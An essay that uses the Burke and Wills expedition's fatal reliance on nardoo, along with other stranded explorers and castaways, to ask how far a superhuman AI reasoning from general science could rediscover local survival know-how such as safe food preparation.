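# Whether superhuman AI could work out local survival know-how from first principles

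## The lost explorers and the question they raise about AI

The lost-explorer argument is an anthropological explanation of why humans can live in so many kinds of places. Its evidence is expeditions whose members starved where other people were living well, and its conclusion is that inherited knowledge, more than intelligence, keeps people alive in such places. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, a 2003 paper by the anthropologists Henrich and McElreath, contains an early version based on the deaths of the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills in Australia. Joseph Henrich has since added other expeditions to the case. The argument is about human evolution, but it also bears on how far an AI's intelligence can make up for knowledge it lacks.

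Local know-how is practical knowledge of how to live in one place, such as which plants are safe to eat and how to prepare them. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. Superhuman AI here means an AI system that reasons and learns much better and faster than any human in every field.

### Cooper Creek, 1861

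The Victorian Exploring Expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north, with nineteen men, twenty-six camels and up to twenty tonnes of equipment. Burke, a police superintendent with no experience of exploration, led it. He set up a depot at Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the dry interior, and in December he continued north with the surveyor Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They took six camels, a horse and food for three months. They reached the tidal swamps of the north coast in February and returned to the creek four months after leaving it, without Gray, who had died four days earlier.

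*Narrative of John King* puts their arrival at the depot at about half past seven in the evening of 21 April 1861. They had two camels left and a pound and a half of dried meat. The depot party had ridden away that day, after burying some provisions beside a tree carved with the word DIG. None of the three men was fit to follow. Wills and King wanted to return by their old track. Burke preferred to make for Mount Hopeless in South Australia, because the expedition's committee had assured him there was a cattle station within 150 miles.

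They tried twice. On the first attempt one camel, Landa, sank in a bog and they shot him. The channels they followed south ran out into plains, and Rajah, the last camel, broke down, so they shot him too. In mid-May they set off again on foot, found no water beyond the sandhills, and turned back forty-five miles from the creek, by Wills's estimate.

Meanwhile the explorers had been eating food from the Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek and shared generously. Wills's *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* records that the explorers received fish and cake on 2 May in exchange for fish-hooks and sugar, and that on 7 May he and Burke were given supper until they could eat no more. The bread at that supper was made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases people grind into flour. The next night Wills's hosts gave him a place in one of their huts and a couple of fat rats baked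 in their skins, which he thought delicious.

The explorers understood that they would have to make this bread themselves, but finding the plant took them ten days. According to King, Burke and Wills went to the Yandruwandha camp to learn how nardoo grew, ate their fill, and could not explain that they wanted someone to show them the seed. On 10 May Wills went out to look and could not find "a single tree of it". Nardoo grows close to the ground and has leaves like clover. When the men went back to ask again, the Yandruwandha had moved, and the men searched up and down the creek for several days without finding them. On 17 May King looked closely at what he had taken for clover and saw the seeds. Wills wrote that they could now support themselves even if they had to wait on the creek for help.

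The explorers were slow to gather nardoo seed and even slower to prepare it. At first they boiled it whole because they had nothing to pound it with. Later they found a pounding stone at some empty huts, but pounding took so long that they made their bread from equal parts nardoo and their remaining flour.

Their best chance of learning more came at the end of May, when Wills walked back to the depot to bury the expedition's field-books. Yandruwandha families fed him on the way there and back, and at one camp two or three people picked the bones out of his fish for him. To test whether the three explorers could live with the Yandruwandha, he stayed for two days, until his hosts signalled that he should leave. Meanwhile, at the explorers' own camp, a man had run off with an oilcloth and Burke had fired a revolver over his head. Late that night a large group arrived with cooked fish in nets,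 and Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and shouted to King to fire. According to King, Burke was afraid that if he was too friendly, they would always be at the camp. When the three men went to settle near the Yandruwandha on 7 June, they found the place deserted.

After that they lived on nardoo, the occasional crow, and the last of the camel meat, which they finished on 15 June. Together they ate four to five pounds of nardoo a day, but they grew weaker. Wills decided to eat less of it and chew tobacco, hoping for some change. "I cannot understand this nardoo at all," he wrote on 20 June, having noticed that it passed through him almost unaltered. In his last entry, probably from 28 June, he recorded a pulse of forty-eight and described his arms and legs as nearly skin and bone, though he still had a good appetite and relished the food. Burke and King left him with nardoo, water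 and firewood and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke died on the third morning. King came back some days later and found Wills dead in the hut.

Henrich and McElreath write that King then wandered off into the desert, delusional, until an Aboriginal group rescued him. In his own account, King acted much more deliberately. He followed footprints in the sand, shooting birds as he went, and the people who heard his gun came out and fed him. After four days they too made signs that he should leave, and he pretended not to understand. He shot crows for them. He also washed a woman's sore arm and dabbed it with silver nitrate, and from then on she and her husband gave him nardoo night and morning. *A W Howitt’s diary* describes how the relief party found King alive on 15 September, "wasted to a shadow" and sitting in a hut his hosts had built for him.

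### King William Island and Darien

As he was dying, Wills wrote in his last letter to his father that his party was starving less from a lack of food than from a lack of nourishment in it (*A Successful Exploration of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*). He compared his position with that of his cousin Harry, who had died on Sir John Franklin's earlier lost expedition.

Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships and three years' food to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. The crews later set out on foot, and every man died. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, point out that the island is the heartland of the Netsilik, an Inuit people who have lived there for almost a thousand years, and that the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald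 Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

In the other case, Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of twenty-seven Americans into the forests of Panama's Isthmus of Darien in 1854, ignoring the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. According to Henrich (2023) in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the party's fishhook broke, and the men could not make a working replacement or a canoe. Separated groups fired guns to signal each other, but nobody heard. The Cuna use drums because low sounds carry better through forest. The men made themselves ill on toxic plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Palm nuts kept most of them alive but damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey party with Cuna canoes and guides reached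 the rest.

### Henrich's inference

The reasoning from these stories goes as follows.

1. The explorers were capable adults with equipment, time to learn, and the strongest possible motive.
2. They could not feed themselves.
3. People of ordinary ability fed themselves in the same places as a matter of routine. Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of that name, remarks that any local adolescent could do what Burke and Wills could not.
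4. The two groups did not differ in native intelligence, so the difference lay in what the local people had learned from those before them.

Each step is open to some argument. The causes of the deaths at Cooper Creek, for example, are disputed. Henrich blames improperly processed nardoo, which depletes the body's vitamin B1. But in September two of Howitt's men caught seventy-two pounds of fish from the same creek in one afternoon.

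Henrich and McElreath go further and hold that the local know-how was itself cumulative culture, made up of skills that no individual could work out in a lifetime. On Henrich's account, each generation inherits a body of information, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and better one, often without anyone being aware of the process. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker disagree, proposing that people adapt to new places by reasoning about cause and effect, devising traps and extracting poisons as the need arises. Boyd and colleagues reply that Franklin's men had the same improvising intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it.

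Boyd and colleagues describe a case that largely avoids the objection that sick and hungry strangers are a poor test of what human reasoning can do. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland killed many of the older people, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks, fish spears and bows. The survivors were at home in the Arctic and remembered that these tools had existed, but they failed to recreate them for about forty years, until Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought them back around 1862. This is better evidence than Burke's expedition, because neither unfamiliar country nor a deadline of a few weeks can explain the failure.

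Henrich also compares people with animals. Howler and spider monkeys prosper in the Darien forest, and he expects that humans would lose a survival contest there even to monkeys from somewhere else. A remark attributed to him similarly notes that the Burke and Wills expedition's camels survived, which is true of some of them. Landa and Rajah died at the creek, and Wills noted that Rajah failed although he had the best of feed and rested half the time. But *What Happened to the Camels of the Burke and Wills Expedition?* (Bourke, 2010) reports that camels Burke had discarded later turned up in New South Wales, one near Wellington in 1865, and Howitt kept crossing the tracks of a stray as he came down the creek. Since camels can graze on what they find, their survival is evidence that the country could support a large animal, but rather weak evidence about how much thinking can achieve.

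The explorers and the local people had about the same intelligence but very different knowledge. Comparing them shows how much knowledge helps people of similar intelligence, but not how quickly a much more intelligent mind, such as a superhuman AI, would have worked out what the explorers didn't know. The monkeys do differ from people in intelligence, but they also differ in instinct and digestion, so comparing them with people doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. Boyd and colleagues conclude that "intelligence alone is not enough", and the cases support this for human intelligence over periods from a few weeks to a few decades.

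### The question

Suppose a superhuman AI had been in the explorers' place on the evening of 21 April 1861, with their stores and a body no stronger or faster than theirs. Suppose too that it knew first principles, meaning general physics, chemistry and biology, but had no recipe for nardoo and no record of how anyone lived on Cooper Creek. Could it have learned what it needed before the food ran out? The camel meat lasted eight weeks from that evening, but only four from the day King found the nardoo plant.

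A superhuman AI in the explorers' place might have used three methods, each of which the explorers tried a little. It could have reasoned from first principles, as Wills did in his last journal entry when he decided that the local diet lacked fat and sugar. It could have experimented. On 10 May Wills boiled some large beans that the Yandruwandha called padlu and found them sweet, easy to cook and plentiful nearly everywhere. Five weeks later he tried eating less nardoo, but learned nothing he could use. The AI could also have asked the people who already knew, as Burke and Wills tried to do, though they lacked the words.

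Real environments make all this harder. Feedback can be slow. Nardoo tasted good and filled the men's stomachs on the evening they ate it, and if it was harming them, the signs took weeks to become clear. Some hazards are rare, so many safe trials do not rule them out. A traveller may cross sea ice safely many times before it gives way, and Inuit hunters judge it by recent weather and by its colour and texture. A practice can also work for reasons that even its users cannot see. Cooks in parts of the Americas traditionally add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. When interviewers asked about the ash, Henrich reports, the cooks said it was just their custom and was not necessary. An agent that believed them could have left out the ash and lost the protection against pellagra.

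## Whether the explorers died for want of know-how

Henrich's argument works only if Burke and Wills died because they did not know what the Yandruwandha knew. Researchers have proposed several causes of death, some of which involve missing know-how more than others.

### What killed Burke and Wills

The commission of inquiry into the expedition attributed the deaths to "fatigue and severe privation". The idea that nardoo poisoned the men came more than a century later. According to Phoenix's doctoral thesis on the expedition, *More like a picnic party* (2017), a researcher named Bergin proposed in 1982 that they died of beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys the vitamin. The biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary independently reached the same diagnosis in 1994.

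In both accounts, the explorers got the processing recipe wrong (the sequence of steps, such as soaking, grinding and heating, that makes a food safe), but the accounts contradict each other about the mistake. Bergin thought the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it and the explorers drank it raw, as porridge. Earl and McCleary thought that baking does little to the enzyme, that the Yandruwandha weakened it with plenty of water, and that the explorers went wrong by baking their flour like Europeans.

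Phoenix shows that the Yandruwandha ate nardoo both ways. Howitt described the women baking it as cakes, while Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of their language, described people eating it with water. The explorers' hosts had served them both forms. Kerwin insisted that people spooned it up with a mussel shell, never with bark or a leaf, and Earl and McCleary believed that contact with plant matter helps the enzyme work. The explorers may have missed the need for a shell, though a spoon touches the food only briefly.

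The calorie figures support plain starvation as the cause of death. A chemist who analysed a small sample of nardoo in 1985 found 128 kilocalories in 100 grams, and estimated that each man needed about 2.2 kilograms a day. According to Wills's journal, they each ate 600 to 750 grams a day, which would have supplied 770 to 960 kilocalories, at best a third of what they needed. One small sample gives only a rough figure, but since nardoo passed through Wills almost unaltered, he may have absorbed even less. Edwin Welch, who was in the relief party that found King, also thought nardoo indigestible and not very nourishing. He added in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek* that this would matter less to people who ate it with other foods, as the Yandruwandha did.

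Wills's symptoms also suggest starvation. His pulse of forty-eight is typical of starvation, whereas beriberi more often speeds up the heart. Severe vitamin B1 deficiency also tends to cause confusion, but Wills wrote lucidly to the end. Phoenix is not quite consistent, since he writes that the men certainly had beriberi and then that these signs do not fit it. He concludes that nardoo may have contributed to the deaths, along with cold and too little food, but that nobody has shown it to be the cause.

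The expedition's doctor, Hermann Beckler, blamed scurvy, dysentery and exhaustion for four other deaths. Scurvy is less likely to have killed Burke and Wills, because on the way back from the Gulf they ate as much purslane as they cared to pick, and purslane contains vitamin C. They were certainly exhausted, having covered about 3,500 kilometres in 127 days.

King's recovery does not settle whether the explorers died for want of know-how. He had eaten the same nardoo as the others, and he recovered among the Yandruwandha, who by their descendants' account fed him fish as well as nardoo bread. So he had more food, a more varied diet, and expert preparation, any of which could have saved him.

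The cause of death determines what a superhuman AI in the explorers' place would have had to work out. If nardoo poisoned them, the AI would have needed a safe way to prepare it. If they starved, it would have had to find about three times as much food energy a day, either from other foods or by gathering faster. Phoenix presumes that the explorers picked up the spore cases one at a time, whereas Yandruwandha women swept them up with canegrass brooms, a method an intelligent newcomer could think of.

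### Burke's decisions and the missing bushcraft

Choices that had nothing to do with nardoo also put the men in this position. Burke had divided his party, chosen to head for Mount Hopeless instead of following the depot party's track, and driven away people who were bringing him fish.

He also took no Aboriginal guide to the Gulf. A chapter of *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills*, edited by Ian Clark and Fred Cahir, treats this as a serious weakness. Phoenix answers that Burke's camels carried 450 litres of water, so he did not need guides to find it. But guides also found food. Two other members of the expedition, Lyons and Macpherson, ran out of provisions in late 1860 but survived. Their Paakantyi guide, Dick, caught snakes, rats and mussels for them, arranged for local people to supply them with nardoo and waterhens, and then walked 300 kilometres for help, living on two small goannas.

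Many colonists thought Burke and Wills lacked ordinary bush skills. One trapper wrote that with a little experience they would have found it "very difficult to die". Howitt was puzzled that they had done so little beyond collecting nardoo. If these critics were right, the explorers lacked some skills that a settler could pick up in a few years, which is much less than the cumulative culture in Henrich's argument. But Phoenix disputes the popular picture of Cooper Creek as a land of plenty. Even in a good season like that of 1861, the Yandruwandha relied on nardoo, which is laborious to prepare and poor in nutrients.

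Almost every explanation of the deaths therefore includes a lack of know-how. It is hard to say how much this lack contributed, because better leadership or a day's difference in timing might have saved the men even if they had learned nothing more about the creek.

### The choice of cases

Boyd and colleagues call such episodes "the lost European explorer experiment". In a typical run, they write, explorers are stranded where local people are flourishing, and then die or suffer terribly. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter on Henrich's website, presents the cases as examples of "ill-fated ventures". Both descriptions include the bad outcome, so a party that managed well on its own would probably not be among the examples. Calculating how often stranded parties fail would require a list of all of them, including those that had no trouble.

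People also retell disasters more than other journeys. Favenc (1908), in *The Explorers of Australia and their life-work*, remarked that Burke's expedition was the most notorious in Australian history, although it discovered very little. The record is also biased the other way, since a party that dies to the last man may leave no story, while survivors write books. A collection of failures can still show that intelligence and a strong motive are sometimes not enough, but not how often they fail.

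### Castaways who managed

In 1864 storms wrecked two ships on uninhabited Auckland Island, some 400 kilometres south of New Zealand's Stewart Island. The figures below come from New Zealand Geographic's *A tale of two shipwrecks*.

| | Grafton | Invercauld |
|---|---|---|
| Date of wreck | January 1864 (summer) | May 1864 (near winter) |
| People aboard | 5 | 25 |
| Reached shore | 5 | 19 |
| Survived | 5 | 3 |
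| Food saved at first | 100 pounds of biscuit, 50 pounds of flour, some pork | A few pounds of biscuit and salt pork |
| State of the ship | Stuck near the shore, with tools, timber, rope and sails | Smashed below high cliffs |

The Grafton's men lived mainly on sea lions, mussels and fish. They built a hut from the ship's timber and local wood. The Department of Conservation's *Grafton wreck and Epigwaitt hut* also lists soap, charcoal, a working forge, and mortar from burnt shells among the things they made. When no rescue came, they planned to build a ship, found that it would take at least eighteen months, and enlarged their small boat instead. At the forge they set a quota of fifty nails a night. They had no tar, so they sealed the seams with a mixture of lime and seal oil. In July 1865 three of them sailed the boat, now seventeen feet long, to Stewart Island in five days, and a ship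 went back for the other two.

The two crews were also led very differently. The Grafton's men elected their captain, Thomas Musgrave, as chief, wrote rules in his Bible and read them aloud every Sunday. The historian Joan Druett, who calls Musgrave's leadership strong (Druett 2019), credits the crew's survival to their character and his steadiness. The Invercauld's captain seemed too shocked to give orders, and his officers still expected the ship's boys to wait on them. An ordinary seaman, Robert Holding, urged the others to forage and eventually took charge of the last three.

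The Invercauld's crew was larger, had almost no tools, and had winter ahead of it. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show how much leadership mattered. The two wrecks are also not a random sample. *Ornithological discovery exploration and research on the Auckland Islands* (2020) counts at least seven shipwrecks that left survivors on the islands between 1864 and 1907, and Petchey, in *The Grafton wreck and Epigwaitt hut site, Auckland Islands*, calls the Grafton the great success story among them.

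The comparison does show a weakness in Henrich's inference, however. The Invercauld's men died on an island with limpets, mussels, fish and seals, none of which needs an elaborate recipe, so starving near food does not prove that a party lacked know-how. The Grafton's success is limited evidence too, because its men knew European crafts and had a wreck full of iron to work with. They were adapting inherited knowledge to a new place more than inventing from nothing.

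Ada Blackjack, a young Iñupiaq seamstress, began with less relevant experience. She had grown up among missionaries in Nome, Alaska, and had never learned to hunt. In 1921 she went with four men to Wrangel Island, off the Arctic coast of Siberia. In January 1923, with food running short, three of the men set out over the sea ice for help and disappeared. The fourth was ill with scurvy and died that June. Blackjack taught herself to trap foxes and to shoot, and she was alive when a ship arrived in August. Her case is good evidence that an adult can learn to hunt with little or no teaching, though she learned with rifles and traps that other people had designed and made.

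### Reinventing stone tools

Castaways bring skills and memories with them, and no one can say afterwards exactly what they knew. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) had more control over prior knowledge in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*. Knapping means striking stone to break off sharp flakes, and people have done it for about 2.6 million years. Many archaeologists took the oldest knapped tools as evidence that their makers had copied the technique from one another.

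The experimenters tested 28 people, each alone, for up to four hours. Each participant had a box with a visible reward inside and a door held shut by a rope. They also had a river cobble, a block of granite and a painted hemisphere of glass, which fractures much like good knapping stone. They received no instruction. In a questionnaire afterwards, 25 participants said they had never seen knapping or learned how to do it, though 22 of those had seen stone tools.

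All 25 tried at least one knapping technique, usually after trying other things first, such as pounding the rope or picking its fibres apart. Without any help, 22 made a cutting tool and used it. The two who had known nothing about stone tools made their first ones after about 21 and 23 minutes. Between them, the untaught participants arrived at all four of the early techniques the experimenters were looking for, including striking the glass with the cobble and throwing it. Most of the researchers whom the team asked beforehand had not predicted the result, according to the University of Tübingen's *Early stone tools were not rocket science*.

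It is a clear counterexample to the idea that people can acquire such skills only by copying, but the task was easy. The participants had the right materials and an obvious goal, and they could tell at once whether an edge was sharp. They had also grown up with knives and broken glass. None of this would have helped Wills find out whether nardoo was slowly harming him.

### How well foragers reason

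Some researchers go further and argue that reasoning accounts for much of what foraging peoples know. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker notes that plants and animals evolve defences against being eaten, such as poison or speed. He argues that other species can overcome these defences only by evolving over many generations, while people can overcome them within a lifetime by reasoning, faster than their prey can adapt.

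Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its mouth. They burn old termite nest at the entrance because it gives off thick smoke, and they seal the other entrances as smoke comes out of them. On one hunt they dug several holes and missed. Then one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. Pinker acknowledges that the hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised the rest. The hunt shows that foragers reason well, but it doesn't show how much they could have achieved without the inherited knowledge.

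The tracker Louis Liebenberg, who has worked for decades with San hunters in the Kalahari, makes a similar case. In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg (2013) distinguishes following an animal sign by sign from what he calls speculative tracking, in which the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predicts where its tracks should appear next, and revises the hypothesis if they are not there. He considers this the same kind of reasoning physicists use, and still held that view in *The CyberTracker Story* (2026). Trackers also correct one another's mistakes about causes. In *Why doesn’t rationality seem to matter anymore?*, Pinker (2021) retells Liebenberg's story of a man who said that the lark's song dries out the soil and makes the roots good to eat. Two others told him that the sun dries the soil, and that the bird only shows what time of year it is.

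Liebenberg's own experience shows both what reasoning can do and how much it depends on prior knowledge. He once found tracks showing that a caracal, a wild cat, had pounced twice, but he found no trace of prey. He did not know that caracals could leap straight up and catch birds in the air, so it took him until the next morning to realise that this one probably had. He had worked out a new fact about the species from marks in the sand. But he also writes that a store of knowledge was lost for good when the master tracker !Nam!kabe Molote died in 1995. That loss would hardly matter if good reasoners could easily rebuild the knowledge.

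Boyd and colleagues accept that people reason, but reply that individuals can seldom reason their way to a whole way of life, because it has too many parts. A stranger on King William Island in November would need layered caribou-skin clothing, a snow house, a lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon, all within a short time. Boyd and colleagues also explain that it is much easier to improve a good inherited bow than to start from nothing, because about half of all small, random changes to a fairly good bow will improve it, while large changes rarely do. This argument assumes that people search largely by trial and error, so it applies less to a mind that can calculate which change will help.

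Real inventions often mix reasoning with luck and copying, as another of their examples shows. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but they were embarrassed by their poor workmanship and hid their plates below the waterline, where the plates turned out to work. Others refined the design over the next fifty years.

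### What people have reinvented

People working alone or in small groups have reinvented simple techniques, such as knapping, whose results they could see at once. They have learned to hunt and trap with ready-made equipment and to live on animals that are obviously edible. With enough salvage, they have also rebuilt technology they already understood. The most impressive example is the Grafton's forge.

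They have done much worse with tools that work only when many details are right at once. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler to make bows from, so the bows had to be short. Their makers curved them backwards for power and lashed sinew along the back to keep them from breaking. The Polar Inuit went forty years without such bows, which fits this pattern, although the group's small numbers may have made the task harder.

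It is hard to say whether the explorers' trouble with nardoo came from a lack of know-how. They were making their own bread from it within a few weeks of first tasting it. Either they missed a step that made it safe, or they never managed to collect enough, and the surviving records do not show which.

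## How far general science would carry a stranded party

General science bears on both mistakes the explorers may have made with nardoo. Biochemistry explains how an enzyme can destroy a vitamin, and physiology explains how much food a working man needs. But people use "first principles" to mean different amounts of knowledge. Strictly, the phrase means physical law alone. More loosely, it means all of present science, including many facts that chemists and biologists learned by examining particular substances and species. Some people also assume that the reasoner has a scientist's instruments, although these supply new observations rather than principles.

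Physical law alone would not have helped the party much. It implies that a body cannot give out more energy than it takes in, so a man who wastes away on full meals is not getting enough from them. Quantum mechanics governs how atoms bond, so a powerful enough reasoner could in principle work out how a given molecule behaves. But it would first have to know which molecules nardoo contains, and that depends on how the plant happened to evolve. Even closely related plants can differ greatly while obeying the same physics. Animal Health Australia's *Amino Acids & Proteins* (2019), a reference chapter on plant poisons, reports that a vitamin-destroying enzyme is 230 times as active in the lush young leaves of common nardoo as in those of narrow-leaved nardoo, a plant of the same genus.

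### An adviser at Cooper Creek

Suppose a superhuman adviser joins Burke, Wills and King on 17 May 1861, the day King found the plant. They have enough camel meat for another four weeks. The adviser can talk with the men and see what they see, but it can't do physical work. It might know only the science of 1861, it might know the science of 2026, or it might also have a field laboratory from 2026.

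Biochemists have studied nardoo since the 1970s, so an adviser that had read everything could look up the answer. To make it reason instead, the modern versions must assume that it has read everything about other plants but nothing about nardoo or life on the creek.

### Thiamine and the enzyme that destroys it

Nardoo's enzyme destroys vitamin B1, or thiamine, which helps several of the body's own enzymes release energy from food. People cannot make thiamine, but they need very little. Ott and Werneke (2020), in *Wernicke’s encephalopathy*, put the recommended intake for a man at 1.4 milligrams a day, which he can get from meat, whole grains and pulses. Symptoms of deficiency can appear within eight weeks on a diet with much less.

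Thiaminase, the enzyme in nardoo, cuts the thiamine molecule in two and joins one half to another molecule, often an amine (a type of nitrogen compound). The reaction cannot happen without this second molecule. The product resembles thiamine closely enough to interfere with the remaining thiamine. The enzyme is not used up in the reaction, so a small amount can destroy a lot of thiamine. In laboratory tests, one gram of dry nardoo spore cases destroyed ten milligrams of thiamine an hour, about a week's supply for a man.

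A full stomach relieves hunger whether or not the food contains thiamine, so the men had no reason to stop eating nardoo. In a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), Philip Clarke quotes Wills's remark that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness. Starving on a bulky, indigestible food would feel much the same without a thiamine deficiency, which is partly why researchers still dispute the cause of death. The nerve damage King later developed does fit a lack of thiamine, however.

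It is not clear how the Yandruwandha avoided the harm. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, they roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less toxic. But Welch described women grinding the flour with water into a paste, runny enough to flow down a groove in the stone, that people ate raw. Heat cannot have made that paste safe. Water might have, because the enzyme has to meet both thiamine and the amine, which happens less often in a thin mixture. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006) similarly suggests that eating with a mussel shell instead of a leaf may have helped, because a leaf could have supplied the other molecule that the enzyme needs.

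People elsewhere used different recipes. In north-west Victoria they roasted the spore cases, threw away the hard shells and ground the spores, according to the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia*. Clarke quotes an 1894 account of people in south-west Queensland who pounded the cases, kneaded the flour with water and baked it in ashes. Grinding is the only step that all these recipes share, and it does not destroy an enzyme. A mixed diet probably protected people at least as much as any recipe did, by supplying thiamine from other foods and limiting how much nardoo they ate.

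### With the science of 1861

The adviser of 1861 could have identified the plant. When Beckler reached Lyons and Macpherson in December 1860, he recognised the nardoo they were living on as a species of *Marsilea*, a genus of ferns. But identifying it would not have alerted the adviser to the danger. People first suspected bracken, a much more common fern, of poisoning livestock in the late nineteenth century, according to the research review *Pteridium aquilinum (L.) Kuhn* (Kato-Noguchi and Kato, 2026), and nobody isolated thiamine until 1926.

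A very good reasoner might still have made some progress by analogy with scurvy. Explorers knew that greens such as purslane prevented scurvy, though nobody could explain why. The reasoner could infer that a plentiful diet can still lack something the body needs, and that scurvy might not be the only disease of this kind. It could also see that the healthy people on the creek ate nardoo with fish.

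On the first day, this adviser could recommend that the men never live on nardoo alone, but eat fish, birds and greens with it and spend more of the day fishing than pounding nardoo. It would not need to know whether the danger was poisoning or starvation, since a wider diet helps with both. The men should also copy everything they had seen the Yandruwandha do with nardoo, down to using a shell as a spoon, because nobody could tell which details mattered.

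Howitt's relief party is a rough check on this advice, because its members lived beside the same creek and had the same scientific knowledge. They often ate pigface, purslane and wild spinach, and they largely avoided the illnesses that Burke's party suffered. But they also had their own supplies, a mild season, an experienced bushman as leader and two Aboriginal guides. Burke's men would have found the advice harder to follow. The Yandruwandha caught fish by staking finely woven nets across a waterhole overnight, and making such nets takes suitable fibre and practice.

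### With the science of 2026

An adviser that knew modern science would suspect thiaminase as soon as it recognised a fern, because the enzyme's known plant sources are ferns and horsetails. If the fern were bracken, the adviser would suspect several more dangers. Kato-Noguchi and Kato list prunasin, which releases cyanide; ptaquiloside, which causes cancer in animals; and a second substance that lowers thiamine levels. The adviser could also infer that heating and soaking are likely remedies, because heat unfolds most enzymes and ptaquiloside dissolves easily in water. Cooks in East Asia soak young bracken in boiling water with wood ash or baking soda, which people believe makes it safe.

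But the adviser still wouldn't know which of these dangers nardoo shares, or how much of each poison the plants on this creek contain. Measurements of ptaquiloside in bracken leaves range from 0.03 to 13.3 milligrams per gram of dry plant, depending on the place, leaf age, soil and method. Sometimes the danger comes more from the soil than from the species, so identifying the plant would not reveal it. *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins* (Dolan, Matulka and Burdock, 2010) describes parts of China where the soil is so rich in selenium that people who ate the local food lost their hair and nails.

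The remedies can also conflict. Boiling nardoo into a soup should weaken the enzyme, but any ptaquiloside would stay in the soup. Boiling-water extracts of bracken have caused tumours in rats. Pouring the water away would remove some of the poison but also some of the food.

### Where sensible reasoning misleads

Earl and McCleary's account of the deaths depends on the claim that thiaminase, an enzyme in nardoo, withstands high temperatures. A modern adviser's most natural mistake would be to assume that cooking destroys it, since thiaminase is a protein and cooking stops most proteins from working. The adviser might well tell the men that baking their nardoo would make it safe.

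The laboratory figures do not fit that claim very well. McCleary and a colleague had reported in 1977 that the enzyme loses half its activity at 60 to 65 °C, and tests on bracken found that half an hour of steam inactivates thiaminase. Earl and McCleary could still be right about the danger, because even if cooking destroyed 99.9 per cent of the enzyme in a day's ration of 600 grams, the rest could break down about six milligrams of thiamine an hour, which is four days' supply. This is a worst case that assumes laboratory conditions, since the enzyme works best in a mildly alkaline liquid and the stomach is acid. Still, an adviser with only general knowledge could not be sure that a cake baked in the ashes was safe.

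Advice about other foods could go wrong too. The Dig Tree's *bush tucker* page says people must eat nardoo with protein, and an adviser might reach the same rule by reasoning. Freshwater mussels would then look like an ideal source of protein. The adviser might also suggest nardoo's young leaves as a green vegetable against scurvy. Animal Health Australia's figures show why both ideas are risky.

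| Food | Thiamine destroyed per hour by one gram, dry weight |
|---|---|
| Nardoo, lush young leaves | 460 mg |
| Freshwater mussels, whole flesh | 90 mg |
| Nardoo, old leaves | 50 mg |
| Nardoo, spore cases | 10 mg |
| Australian bracken, young leaves | 4 mg |

Weight for weight, raw mussels have nine times the enzyme activity of the spore cases they are meant to compensate for, and the young leaves have forty-six times as much. Thorough cooking would reduce the risk from mussels, but the adviser would have to know about the risk.

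An adviser that assumed nardoo flour had about as much energy as wheat flour would make the same kind of mistake, and would see little reason to fear starvation. A hundred grams of wheat flour contains roughly 350 kilocalories, nearly three times what the 1985 analysis found in nardoo.

An adviser could also be too cautious. Because bracken contains four known poisons, it might forbid nardoo altogether, depriving the men of the one plant food they could gather in quantity. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo routinely, and researchers who fed it to sheep failed to make them ill, although sheep on nardoo pastures have died in large numbers.

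The best first-day advice from the science of 2026 would therefore guard against several dangers. The men should boil the flour in plenty of water for at least half an hour instead of baking it, avoid eating the leaves, and cook any mussels well. They should eat their camel meat and the nardoo at different meals, so that the enzyme in the nardoo might not destroy the thiamine in the meat. They should also look for other food from the start, as the adviser of 1861 would have told them. The modern adviser has better reasons for this advice and probably a better recipe. Most of that improvement comes from research on bracken, which vets and chemists investigated because farm animals were dying.

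### Predicting toxicity from a molecule's structure

A superhuman adviser might also try to calculate which substances are poisonous, without waiting for animals to die. Computer models already attempt this. In *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery*, Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2025) used the original data from Tox21, a competition that ended in 2015, to see how much the field had improved. Each model receives the structures of 647 compounds and predicts which will be active in twelve laboratory tests of toxic effects. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

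The winner from 2015 still had the highest score, 0.846. A type of neural network from 2017 scored 0.844. OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS 120B, which had no training on the task, scored 0.703. That is well above guessing, and stronger language models may do better, but it is too low to rely on when deciding what to eat. Ebner and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether toxicity prediction has improved substantially in ten years.

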